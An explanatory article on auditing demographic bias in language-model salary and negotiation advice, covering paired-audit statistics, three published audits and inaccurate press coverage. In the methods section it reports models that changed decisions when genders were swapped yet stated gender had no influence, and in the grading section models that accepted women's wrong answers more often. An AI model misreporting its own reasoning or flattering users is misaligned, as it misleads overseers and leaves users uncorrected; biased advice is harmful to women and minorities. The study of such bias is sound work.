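# How gender, ethnicity and status cues change bargaining by language models

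## Demographic cues in a simulated negotiation and how their effect is measured

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can advise a job candidate on what salary to request or bargain with suppliers for a company. Researchers also have models play buyers, sellers or employees to study how they bargain, and some propose using them for virtual bargaining, which means deciding what to do by working out what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. In any of these uses, the model may also receive a demographic persona, which is a description of somebody's gender, ethnicity, age or status. Experiments have shown that changing only this description can change the salary a model proposes, the terms it prioritizes and the price it settles on.

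A single job negotiation supplies most of the vocabulary. An employer would pay a new marketing manager up to $140,000 a year. The candidate would accept $100,000 and would turn down anything less. These two limits are the parties' reservation values, the worst outcome each would take before walking away. The $40,000 between them is the surplus: any salary in that range leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the bargaining decides how they divide it. If they agree on a salary P, the candidate's surplus share is

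(P − 100,000) / (140,000 − 100,000).

At $125,000 the candidate gets 62.5% of the surplus and the employer 37.5%.

The candidate also has a target, the salary she aims for, say $130,000. A lower target costs her money only to the extent that it lowers the final salary. Suppose a model suggests $130,000 to a man and $126,000 to an otherwise identical woman, and the whole difference carries through to the agreement. Her salary is about 3% lower, but she loses a tenth of the surplus. In audits of salary advice, researchers usually ask the model for a single figure without stating the reservation values, so they can measure the gap only in dollars. Measuring it as a share of the surplus requires an experiment that fixes both reservation values.

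### Three places for a cue

Persona cues can describe the model, the person using it, or the other party in the negotiation.

| Whom the cue describes | One-line prompt | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "You are a woman applying for this job. What salary do you ask for?" | Simulated demand |
| The user | "I am a woman applying for this job. What salary should I ask for?" | Advice |
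| The other party | "I am hiring, and the candidate is a woman. What salary should I offer?" | Treatment by the other side |

When the cue describes the model, the model is playing a woman, and a lower figure means that it portrays women as asking for less. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of simulated price negotiations, shows how experimenters write such a part. The prompt gives the seller an item to sell, a target price and a personality, and instructs it to bargain for a higher price. Because the prompt sets the target, a persona has less room to change what the model aims for, though it can still change how the model bargains. If the prompt left out the target, the persona could influence both.

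When a demographic cue describes the user, the model gives advice, which a real person may follow or ignore. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025), the user opens with a sentence such as "I am a migrant" and then asks what salary to request in an interview in Denver.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models what to offer for a bicycle, a car or a house, and varied only the seller's name. The name is a cue about the other party, who never sees the conversation. A low offer hurts that person and favours the user, whereas in salary advice to a candidate a low figure hurts the user.

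Whether a model's advice shows a gender gap can depend on who asks for it. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked four versions of ChatGPT about the same hire, either as the candidate or as the hiring manager. When the candidate asked and gave pronouns, all four versions recommended more for "he" than for "she", by roughly $1,000 on average. When the manager asked about a candidate called "he" or "she", no version showed a significant difference. An audit that used only one of these voices would have missed this contrast. The comparison is imperfect, though, because candidates stated their pronouns in a separate sentence, while the manager used one in passing.

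### Explicit, implicit and status cues

The wording of a cue also matters. An explicit cue states the group ("I am a woman"). An implicit cue only suggests it, for example through a first name, a pronoun, dialect or the user's earlier conversations. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares three ways to write a persona: a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", a description such as "a Hispanic woman", and a list of the same facts under category labels.

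Implicit cues are closer to ordinary use, since few people state their race before asking about pay, but they convey a user's demographic group less reliably. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a benchmark for implicit bias, notes that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French. A model may also fail to infer the group from the cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when the prompt stated their race, but in 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names, when it gave only a first name.

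Explicit cues also have a weakness, because a user who volunteers her gender may seem to be asking for an answer tailored to it. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared cues across seven models. They found significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons when users stated their group explicitly, but in 1 of 24 when the cue was a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They suggest the apparent request for a tailored answer as a possible reason.

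The choice of cue can therefore determine the result. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on salary advice. In each model, for both race and gender, at least two cues for the same pair of groups produced gaps in opposite directions. Across salary, health and legal questions, an audit with a single cue would have given a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues in 22.6% of cases for gender and 32.4% for race. First names differed from the majority less often than the average cue, and for gender they never did.

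Weeber and colleagues report that salary answers under all six of their cues correlated above 0.98. This seems to be the opposite result, but the two findings are probably compatible, because a junior clerk and a senior engineer get very different figures whatever the cue. That spread between jobs would keep the correlation high even if a small gap between women and men changed sign from one cue to another.

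Cues about a person's status raise a further difficulty because some carry information an employer might legitimately use. Sorokovikova and colleagues compared expatriates, migrants and refugees, and found that suggested salaries tended to be higher for expatriates and mostly lower for refugees. "Refugee" might hint at an interrupted career, but "expatriate" and "migrant" can describe the same person with the same qualifications, so a gap between those two is hard to justify. A prestigious university is also a strong status cue. In the audit by Geiger and colleagues, a Harvard degree raised the recommended salary by about $7,100 on average over a prompt that named no university, about seven times the gap between "he" and "she". A degree from Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, raised it by about $1,400, which suggests that the models were responding more to the name's associations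 than to anything known about the school's graduates.

### The paired audit

All these comparisons use a paired audit, which changes only the demographic cue in otherwise identical prompts and compares the answers. The method comes from civil-rights investigations that sent matched pairs of testers to apply for the same housing or job, and from a 2004 field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name.

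For the marketing manager, the auditor starts with a template that holds the job, city, degree and experience constant and leaves one slot for the cue. A version without the slot serves as a control. The auditor then submits each version many times, because a model's output is partly random and can be $125,000 once and $130,000 the next time. Geiger and colleagues repeated each prompt 13 times, Sorokovikova and colleagues 30 times, and Salinas and colleagues 100 times for every combination of 40 names and 42 templates, for a total of 168,000 answers.

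Next comes the comparison of means. If the answers average $130,000 for men and $128,000 for women, the gap is $2,000. The usual standardised effect size, Cohen's d, divides that gap by the standard deviation of the answers within the groups:

d = (mean for men − mean for women) / standard deviation.

For a $2,000 gap and a standard deviation of $10,000, d is 0.2, which is conventionally called small, while 0.5 is medium. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports values between 0.14 and 0.56 for salary targets in four models. Using d makes studies with different salaries comparable, but it needs careful interpretation in an audit of a model, where the standard deviation reflects the variety of the prompts and the model's randomness rather than differences between people. An experimenter can reduce that randomness by lowering a setting called temperature,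 which makes d larger for the same gap in dollars.

Last, the auditor has to correct for the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the cue made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a hundred comparisons of a cue that does nothing would produce about five "significant" results. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Geiger and colleagues adjusted their p-values for the tests in each set and then also applied a threshold of 0.0005 (0.05/100), which was stricter than necessary.

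Models can misreport whether gender affected their answers, so asking them is an unreliable way to measure its effect. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), models chose between competing values in scenarios with gendered roles. Some frequently changed their decision when the genders were swapped, yet labelled gender as having no influence.

### What 80,000 answers can establish

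In their confirmatory study, Born and colleagues sent 20,000 queries to each of four models, 80,000 in total. This is a very large sample of four models' answers rather than a sample of 80,000 people, which affects how to interpret a p-value.

With 10,000 answers for women, 10,000 for men and again a standard deviation of $10,000, the standard error of the gap is about $141, so a gap of $500 would give a p-value below 0.001 with a d of only 0.05. Researchers who want a smaller p-value can buy more queries, which are cheap. Geiger and colleagues paid $107.60 for 395,200 of them. Of the 30 pairs of pronoun conditions that differed significantly in their study, 16 had a median difference of zero, in part because the models tended to answer in steps of $5,000.

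An auditor also can't learn how a model responds to other prompts by repeating one prompt more often. That requires more names, templates, occupations and models, and their variety is a better guide to an audit's strength than the total number of queries. Salinas and colleagues used 40 names, so they could show that a few unusual ones did not cause the gaps they found. Born and colleagues limit their conclusions to the model versions they audited, which seems right because companies replace them often. In the audit by Geiger and colleagues, the version of ChatGPT affected the salary more than the pronoun did.

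Even a well-measured gap does not settle whether the model should have produced it. Someone might defend the gap as accurate statistical discrimination, which means treating an individual according to the average of their group, and running more queries cannot resolve that dispute.

### Fidelity to human negotiators

A paired audit compares a model with itself. Testing fidelity, or whether the model behaves like the people it simulates, requires comparing it with human data on the direction of a difference, its size, and the conditions under which it grows or disappears.

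Suppose, for illustration, that women applying for the marketing job set targets $3,000 below men's, and that this gap disappears once the employer publishes a pay range. A model that sets women's targets $9,000 below men's gets the direction of the gap right but triples its size. If the gap persists when the prompt includes the pay range, the model also fails to reproduce the effect of publishing the range.

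Language models reproduce the direction of human experimental effects better than their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on language models as substitutes for experimental participants. In the largest comparison it discusses, of 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. This second result is a concern for studies of gender in bargaining, where the human difference may be zero in some settings. Testing models only on effects that people show would miss a gender difference that appears only in the model. Hullman and colleagues also find that simulated and human effects have moderate to high correlations, but that models overestimate the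 size of the effects.

Interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, as the pay range does in the example, are even harder for models to reproduce. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which draws on the same replication project, reports a GPT-4 success rate of 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), an earlier test on a different set of findings, reports 76% for main effects and 27% for interactions. The original studies may explain some of the gap, since interactions also replicate poorly among humans.

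In the purchase scenarios of *What's in a Name?*, Salinas and colleagues found that adding a market estimate to the prompt, such as a book value of $15,000 for the car, made the suggested offers virtually identical across race and gender. Adding a description of the house without a price did not equalize the offers, and it reversed the gender gap. These results count as fidelity only if human buyers respond to the same information in the same way, which an audit of models alone cannot show.

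Similar outcomes can also hide differences in how models and humans bargain. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on methods for negotiation research, summarises an experiment in which groups of humans and groups of models reached a similar total surplus in a bargaining game. The models made cautious proposals that the other players usually accepted, while the humans conceded less and were refused more often. Simulated job candidates may therefore reach the same average salary as real candidates through demands and concessions that real candidates would not make.

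## Two early audits of salary advice from chatbots

Geiger et al. and Sorokovikova et al. asked chatbots what salary a job candidate should request. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their dollar figures are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs are still instructive. Press coverage of the Sorokovikova audit in 2025 spread two figures that do not appear in the paper.

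### One job at Google and four versions of ChatGPT

Geiger and colleagues collected their data in June 2024, posted a preprint later that year and published the audit in the journal PLOS ONE in February 2025. In every prompt, a recent graduate with two years of relevant internships is joining Google in the San Francisco Bay Area as a "Program Manager II", and the user asks what the opening offer should be, as a single dollar figure without an explanation. Half of the prompts are written as if by the candidate and half as if by the hiring manager. The researchers also varied the candidate's pronouns ("he", "she", "they" or none), university (49 names or none) and degree subject (18 subjects or none), which made 7,600 different prompts for each version of ChatGPT.

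| Version | Candidate's figure minus manager's: median (mean) | "He" minus "she", candidate asking (mean) | "He" minus "she", manager asking (mean) | Harvard minus no university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | $7,500 ($4,321) | $847 | $331 | $8,090 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | $20,000 ($13,369) | $783 | −$339 | $7,475 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | $25,000 ($22,907) | $1,324 | $132 | $7,636 |
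| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $23,000 ($22,357) | $809 | −$551 | $5,198 |

Switching the person asking from candidate to manager moved the mean suggested salary about 5 times as far as changing "she" to "he" in the oldest version, and about 28 times as far in GPT-4o. Few people would call this discrimination, since a candidate has reason to open high and a manager has reason to open low. But the gap determines how far apart the two sides start, and its median ranged from $7,500 to $25,000 depending on the version.

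For candidates, the version itself mattered even more. GPT-4o's median recommendation to them was $35,500 above that of the June 2023 version. (The article's text gives a rise of $25,000, but its tables agree with one another on the larger figure.)

If the two sides used different versions, the candidate could be advised to ask for less than the company was about to offer. The tables imply that a manager advised by GPT-4o would open about $8,100 above a candidate advised by the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. This could easily have happened at the time, because ChatGPT switched free users from GPT-4o to that older version after about ten questions in three hours. If the candidate had used GPT-4o and the manager GPT-3.5, the two sides would have started about $43,800 apart.

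### Which differences survived correction

The audit includes 48 comparisons between pronouns, covering six pairs of conditions for two kinds of user in four versions. After a Bonferroni correction for all 48, a comparison passed the stricter threshold of 0.0005 only if its original p-value was below about 0.00001. Thirty passed, including all four comparisons between "he" and "she" for candidates but none of the four between "he" and "she" for managers.

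Two of the four comparisons for managers missed significance only because the threshold was stricter than the usual 0.05. Their p-values after the correction were about 0.005 and 0.006. In both cases the figure for "she" was higher, by $339 in the January 2024 version and $551 in GPT-4o. The results therefore don't show that the models ignored the pronoun when a manager asked. The differences were small and did not consistently favour men.

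For universities and degree subjects, the researchers did not run pairwise tests. They fitted a regression to each version's answers, which treats the recommended salary as a sum:

salary = base + voice + pronoun + university + subject

Each term after the base is a fixed dollar amount, and the university or subject term is zero if the prompt doesn't name one. The Harvard column in the table gives one of these terms. At the other end of the list, the University of Phoenix's online programme lowered the recommendation by $4,465 on average, so replacing Phoenix with Harvard raised it by more than $11,500, over ten times the gap between "he" and "she". In the oldest version, Harvard alone added more than the mean difference between candidate and manager.

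Because this formula only adds effects together, it cannot show whether the gender gap is wider in subjects that men dominate. Geiger and colleagues suggest studying this in later work.

Degree subjects had an even wider range. Computer science added $5,991 on average and history subtracted $12,558. In three of the four versions, the gap between the best- and worst-paid subjects exceeded the mean difference between candidate and manager. Part of that gap comes from comparing the extremes of a list of 18. The prompt also said that the Google project required expertise in the candidate's subject, so changing the subject changed the job as well as the candidate, and the models may have been pricing both.

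A university can also be an implicit cue about ethnicity. The list included six historically Black colleges and three tribal colleges, which serve Native Americans. Both versions of GPT-3.5 placed five of the six Black colleges and all three tribal colleges in the lower half by salary, whereas GPT-4 placed the same number of each in the upper half.

It is hard to tell whether the older versions were responding to ethnicity or to prestige, because comparisons between universities tied in the US News rankings give conflicting results. The June 2023 version recommended about $1,800 less for graduates of Florida A&M, which is historically Black, than for graduates of the University of Alabama, which has the same rank. But it recommended about $1,800 more for graduates of Howard, also historically Black, than for graduates of the University of Arizona, which ties with Howard.

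### A question with no correct answer

An opening salary demand has no correct answer, which is partly why Geiger and colleagues chose the task. The best demand depends on the most that the employer would pay, which the candidate doesn't know, and on how much risk of a refusal she will accept. An auditor therefore can't check whether a model makes more mistakes for one group, as with exam questions. A recommendation of $107,000 to a woman isn't wrong in itself, and the bias becomes visible only when the model recommends $108,000 to a man with the same qualifications.

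Such a comparison does not show whether the model advises women to ask for too little or men to ask for too much. The prompt without pronouns may not be a reliable baseline, because adding a sentence about pronouns may have raised the figure whichever pronouns it gave. Among candidates' prompts, the one without pronouns produced the lowest average in all four versions. Adding a sentence with "she/her" pronouns raised the recommendation by $326 to $2,356, although the increases in GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were not statistically significant after the correction. Comparing women only with the prompt without pronouns could therefore have suggested that the models favoured women.

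Deciding which differences count as bias also takes judgment. Geiger and colleagues call the choice of a statistical test for discrimination "a normative and political decision". They tested gender against the assumption that it should make no difference. For universities, they estimated only the size of the effect, because employers routinely take degrees into account. They leave open whether the name of a candidate's university should still affect the offer once an employer has decided to hire her.

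The older models were more likely to warn users that the question had no firm answer. The June 2023 version often did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number, and 64% of its answers to candidates were longer than 100 bytes, roughly a sentence or more. Some of these gave a range and advised the user to research the market. The newer versions gave only a number almost every time.

Geiger and colleagues tested a single scenario, so they decline to certify any version as biased or fair. But they argue that their results shift the burden of proof. They write that anyone who wants to use a language model for salary advice should assume it is biased and run a similar audit with prompts from their own setting. They also describe their study as in one sense obsolete after a month, because OpenAI released new models so often.

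### Sex, ethnicity and migrant status in Denver

Sorokovikova and colleagues covered more groups and used models from several companies, but gave less information about the candidate. The prompt may start with a sentence stating the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant type. The user then says they are applying for a job, such as Senior Specialist in Medicine in Denver in 2024, and asks what annual base salary to request as an initial offer. Again, the model must reply with only a dollar value.

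The jobs are in business administration, engineering, law, medicine and the social sciences, each at junior and senior levels. The researchers chose Denver because its employers vary more in size and probably in politics than those in the San Francisco Bay Area, where technology salaries are unusually high. They ran every combination of persona, field and level 30 times on each of four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus.

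Unlike the Google prompt, this one includes no degree or previous experience, so the recommended salary may depend on the education and career the model associates with the persona.

Sorokovikova and colleagues report that the models recommended lower salaries for women than for men, and higher salaries for expatriates than for refugees. They also report lower recommendations for people of colour and people of Hispanic origin. The paper plots the averages but doesn't tabulate the gaps in dollars, so its main numerical result is a count of significant differences. The personas form ten pairs, with one for sex, six for ethnicity and three for migrant type. Each pair was compared across five fields and two levels, giving 100 comparisons per model. Mixtral had 34 significant differences, Qwen 30, Claude 26 and GPT-4o Mini 21, which is 111 out of 400, or 27.8%.

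Chance alone would produce about 20 significant pairs out of 400. The paper does not mention correcting for multiple comparisons in these tests, though the researchers did so in their knowledge test. The 111 significant pairs are far too many to attribute to chance, but some are probably false positives.

The total also doesn't show the large differences between kinds of cue. For each field and level, the researchers tested whether at least one persona in a group differed significantly from another, and marked the results on their charts. The counts below show how many marks out of ten each model received in the main set of runs.

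| Personas compared | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o Mini | Mixtral 8x22B | Qwen 2.5 Plus | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, male | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Asian, Black, Hispanic, White | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 19 |
| Expatriate, migrant, refugee | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 37 |
| Female Hispanic refugee, male Asian expatriate | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 35 |

Migrant status changed the salary advice far more consistently than sex did. In GPT-4o Mini, for example, migrant status made a significant difference in every field at both levels of seniority, while sex did so only for senior medical jobs.

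The evidence on which fields have a gender gap is weaker. The runs in the table used a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers repeated the experiment at 0.1. At 0.6, the advice differed significantly by sex in all four models for senior medical jobs and in none for engineering jobs. At 0.1, it differed significantly in only one model for senior medical jobs and in three for engineering jobs.

The small number of runs may partly explain this instability. With 30 answers in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's d is about 0.7 or more. Smaller differences will often be significant in one set of runs but not in the next. Sorokovikova and colleagues propose the number of significant pairs as a possible measure of a model's bias, but this number would almost certainly rise if they ran each prompt more times.

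The last row compares two compound personas, one combining the characteristics with the highest average salary recommendations and the other combining those with the lowest. "Asian" had a higher average than "White", so the high-salary persona is Asian. In 35 of 40 combinations of model, field and level, the models recommended significantly higher salaries to the "Male Asian expatriate" than to the "Female Hispanic refugee". Sorokovikova and colleagues take this as a sign that the biases tend to compound.

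The numbers give only limited support to that conclusion. Migrant type alone had produced a significant difference in 37 of 40 combinations, so the words "expatriate" and "refugee" might account for most of the result. The researchers didn't compare a female Hispanic refugee with a male Asian refugee, which would have shown whether sex and ethnicity add anything to the effect of migrant type.

They acknowledge that few users would mention all three characteristics in one question, but they worry that an assistant with memory could collect all three over many conversations and adjust its advice without the user noticing. This is plausible, but the audit tested only explicit statements, and Weeber and colleagues later found that names in the system prompt had much weaker effects.

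### The same personas on tests and in grading

Before asking about salaries, Sorokovikova and colleagues checked whether a persona changes how well a model answers exam questions. They told the model that it was, for example, a female or a Hispanic person, and gave it 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of general knowledge, on 18 subjects ranging from high-school physics to jurisprudence. Of 720 comparisons between personas, 5 were statistically significant, and 2 remained so after correction for multiple testing.

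Chance alone would probably produce fewer significant results than the 36 or so one might expect, because the test uses only the questions that one persona answered correctly and the other incorrectly. There were probably few of these, since the researchers set a low temperature and a persona is unlikely to change a model's answer to a physics question.

The contrast with salary advice suggests that an audit based on exam scores can miss a bias that appears when users ask about money. The comparison is limited because the tests differed in more than the task. The persona described the model in the knowledge test but the user in the salary question. The researchers also ran each exam question only once for each model and persona, and each salary prompt 30 times.

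In a third experiment, the user claimed to be male or female, presented an exam question with an answer already chosen, and asked whether the answer was correct. The answer was right in one set of prompts and wrong in another. Wherever acceptance rates differed significantly by sex, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong.

The researchers did not correct these results for multiple comparisons, saying that they were comparing only one pair of personas. But four models, 18 subjects and two kinds of answer make 144 tests, and about seven of those would be significant by chance. Chance results would probably have favoured men sometimes and women other times, so the shared direction of the significant results is better evidence of an effect than their number.

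A general tendency to rate women lower would not explain these results. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that flaws in alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, may have made the models more agreeable towards groups that usually face stereotypes, but they did not test this explanation. The leniency can also harm the women who receive it, because a user who is told that her wrong answer is right loses the chance to correct it.

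### The $280,000 and $400,000 figures

The salary experiment attracted press attention in the summer of 2025. In a press release titled *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), THWS, the German university where co-author Ivan Yamshchikov is a professor, announced that language models "systematically recommend lower salary targets to women". The story's best-known numbers come from *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025), published two weeks later by the technology news site The Next Web. The site reported that OpenAI's o3 model advised a female applicant to request $280,000 and a male applicant to request $400,000. Yamshchikov told the site that prompts differing by two letters produced recommendations $120,000 a year apart.

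These figures do not come from the published audit. The paper does not list o3 among its five models, and the salary axes on its charts have no label above $150,000. The Next Web credits screenshots of the two answers to Yamshchikov, who may have produced them as a separate demonstration. The screenshots may well be genuine, but one answer for each sex is not enough to distinguish a gender gap from ordinary variation between runs.

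The Next Web also reports that the team asked five models for a target salary, but the paper's table of significant salary differences covers only four. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, appears only in a check on how to score the knowledge test. The article describes user profiles with the same education and experience, but the published prompt includes neither. It also mentions tests of career choices and goal-setting that are not in the paper.

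The Next Web's claim that chatbots "consistently" advise women to ask for lower salaries is too strong for these results. Sex made a significant difference in 12 of 40 combinations of model, field and level, and in 1 of 10 for GPT-4o Mini, the only OpenAI model in the salary experiment. Geiger and colleagues provide better evidence for the headline about ChatGPT, since all four versions they tested recommended lower salaries to candidates with "she/her" pronouns. But the gap they found was about 1% of the salary, compared with 30% in the o3 example.

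TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* repeats the confusion. It presents the o3 answers, which it describes as advice to a medical specialist in Denver, alongside tests of models that are in the paper, including Llama. It also credits the researchers with finding that first names can trigger disparities in employment advice, but the paper attributes that finding to earlier work by Nghiem and colleagues.

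In Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, a blogger reports that he ran the prompt once and o3 gave the higher figure to the woman. He rightly says that this proves little and that such tests need many repetitions. But he too assumes that the study used o3, and he takes $280,000 and $400,000 to be the extremes of its results.

His next attempt, which asked for a short explanation instead of a bare number, was more informative. In one of its reasons, o3 cited the lower average pay of female physicians and recommended opening 5 to 10% above the 75th percentile of local salaries to offset it. This is again one conversation, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its figure. But it raises the possibility that a model gives women different advice when it is asked to explain its answer. Both audits demanded a bare number, and neither compared the results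 with answers to an open question.

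## A 2026 audit of salary targets and negotiation priorities for women and men

In an audit published in October 2026, Born and colleagues asked the models open questions and looked at more than salary. A job offer also includes terms such as equity, parental leave and remote work, and a candidate who prepares with a chatbot gets advice on which of these to raise. The models recommended lower salaries to women than to men and gave them different negotiation priorities.

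### From open answers to a list of 25 terms

Study 1 was exploratory. The researchers based its prompts on how mid-career and senior professionals had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses at two large American universities. In each prompt, a candidate aged 35 or 45 stated their gender and was negotiating for a job as a marketing manager, a computer and information systems manager or a management consultant. The prompts deliberately gave few other details, leaving the models to infer what such a person might want. The 6,000 queries amount to 500 for each combination of gender, age and occupation.

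Open answers are realistic but hard to compare, because one may mention "two days a week from home" and another "a hybrid schedule". The researchers used rules and language-processing software to extract 139,151 mentions of employment terms, about 23 per answer. They converted the phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when phrases have similar meanings. They then grouped neighbouring phrases and checked the groups by hand. The 25 terms in the next study came from the resulting taxonomy.

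They preregistered Study 2, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. The model recommended a target salary and a salary range, then ranked the 25 terms from highest to lowest priority. A fixed list makes the answers easy to compare but prevents the model from raising anything else.

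Born and colleagues used several names for each gender, all stereotypically White. They restricted the names this way for simplicity, since other audits suggest that race and ethnicity may also change the advice. Their results therefore don't show what the models would recommend to a Black or Hispanic woman.

Using both stated gender and first names was a sensible precaution, since Tonneau and colleagues had found that changing the cue could reverse the direction of a salary gap. In this audit, both cues gave the same direction.

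### A tenfold difference between models

In Study 1, recommendations for men were on average $2,408 higher than those for women (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720). They were higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age.

In Study 2, all four models recommended significantly higher salaries to men than to women. The gap ranged from $1,594 in Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and averaged $5,820. Born and colleagues advise against relying on this average because it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. They put more emphasis on the individual models' results and their shared direction.

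Simple arithmetic supports their caution. With equal numbers of queries per model, the four gaps add up to about $23,280, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for more than two-thirds of that. The other three gaps average about $2,455 and none can be much above $4,200, so the average gap of $5,820 is larger than the gap in three of the four models. A fifth model with no gap would have lowered the average to about $4,660. The narrow confidence interval around the average, $5,547 to $6,092, does not account for the choice of models.

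Even the smallest of these gaps is larger than the roughly $1,000 gap that Geiger and colleagues found in older versions of ChatGPT. This is only weak evidence that the problem has grown, because the two studies used different jobs and prompts.

The models also recommended wider salary ranges to men than to women. The difference in width averaged $2,961 and varied by model from $919 to $6,892. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, with a range $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. For GPT-5.4-mini, the widths were $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women.

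Born and colleagues interpret the wider range as greater flexibility for men, but it's less clear that this is an advantage. If the range is centred on the target, widening it raises the top and lowers the bottom by the same amount, so a candidate who treats the bottom as a reservation value would accept less. The higher targets may also explain part of the difference, because a range of plus or minus 15% is wider in dollars at a higher salary.

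The lack of information in the prompts probably contributes to the gap too. Salinas and colleagues found that offers for a car became almost identical across groups once the prompt included the car's book value. A candidate who pastes in an offer letter or a published pay range might also see a much smaller gap. Born and colleagues leave open how pay-transparency rules would affect their results, and whether they apply outside the United States or in languages other than English.

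### What the models put first

In the open answers of Study 1, standard terms such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for women and men, but less common terms did not. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave. Advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options, 64% of those of severance packages and 89% of those of client engagement. These percentages are shares of each term's mentions, so the first does not mean that 80% of women received advice about childcare.

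Study 2 reports the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a model puts remote work among its top five terms for half of the men, which gives odds of 1 to 1. With the reported odds ratio of 2.32, the odds for women would be 2.32 to 1, so remote work would be in the top five for about 70% of them. Women would then be 1.4 times as likely as men to get this advice, not 2.32 times. The odds ratio for equity is 0.61, so if equity were in the top five for 50% of men, it would be in the top five for about 38% of women.

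| Term | Odds ratio, women compared with men | Women's chance of a high ranking if men's is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
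| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Remote work had the largest odds ratio, but the quiz in *Interactive*, Scripps News' public explainer of the audit, marks it as a wrong answer.

The models ranked 10 of the 25 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. This count makes the result look broader than it is because rankings are relative. A model that moves remote work and parental leave up the list for women has to move other terms down, even if it associates those terms with neither gender. That may be why technology and equipment ranked higher for men. The open answers in Study 1 are useful here because a model can mention childcare without leaving out equity.

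To check whether the differences followed traditional roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). They compared these ratings with how much more priority the models gave each term for men than for women. Spearman's correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), was −0.71. So the more people associated a term with caregiving, the less priority the models tended to give it for men relative to women.

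The relationship is strong and appeared in all four models. But the calculation has only 25 data points, one for each term, so its confidence interval is wide (−0.86 to −0.45), and more queries would do little to narrow it. The raters judged what people traditionally associate with each role, so the correlation shows that the advice resembles a stereotype, not that it reflects what women and men want. Born and colleagues argue that even an accurate guess about women's average preferences would be statistical discrimination against a woman who had revealed nothing about her own.

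### Why the agenda may matter more than the number

A lower salary target affects one term of the contract, but a list of priorities can determine which terms the parties discuss. A typical open answer contains about 23 terms. Few candidates would raise them all, so they are more likely to raise the ones the model emphasizes.

In a hypothetical case, an employer would give a new manager both remote work and equity worth $15,000 a year if she asked for them. Her chatbot ranks remote work near the top of her negotiation priorities and equity near the bottom, so she asks only for remote work and gets it. She loses $15,000 a year, more than two and a half times the average gap in salary targets. If she would rather avoid a long commute than have the money, the ranking served her well. But the chatbot couldn't have based the ranking on that preference, because she had told it only her job, age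 and gender.

The terms that the models favoured for men can also affect later jobs. Born and colleagues point out that client-facing work and mobility help people build skills and contacts that lead to promotion, and that equity can build wealth. They acknowledge that the differences for many individual terms are modest, and their audit doesn't measure the effect of any term on a career. The claim that the choice of terms to negotiate matters more than the salary figure is therefore an argument that still needs testing.

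The argument that such steering is hard to notice is stronger. A woman who is told to ask for $150,000 can look up what similar jobs pay. She has no comparable way to check a list that puts flexible hours above equity, because each item is reasonable and she never sees the list that a man with the same background would receive. Employers can compare the contracts they give to women and men, but a candidate would have to run her own paired audit.

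Auditors can also miss a difference in priorities. The audits by Geiger and colleagues and by Sorokovikova and colleagues collected only dollar figures, so a model that gave women and men the same figure but different priorities would have passed both.

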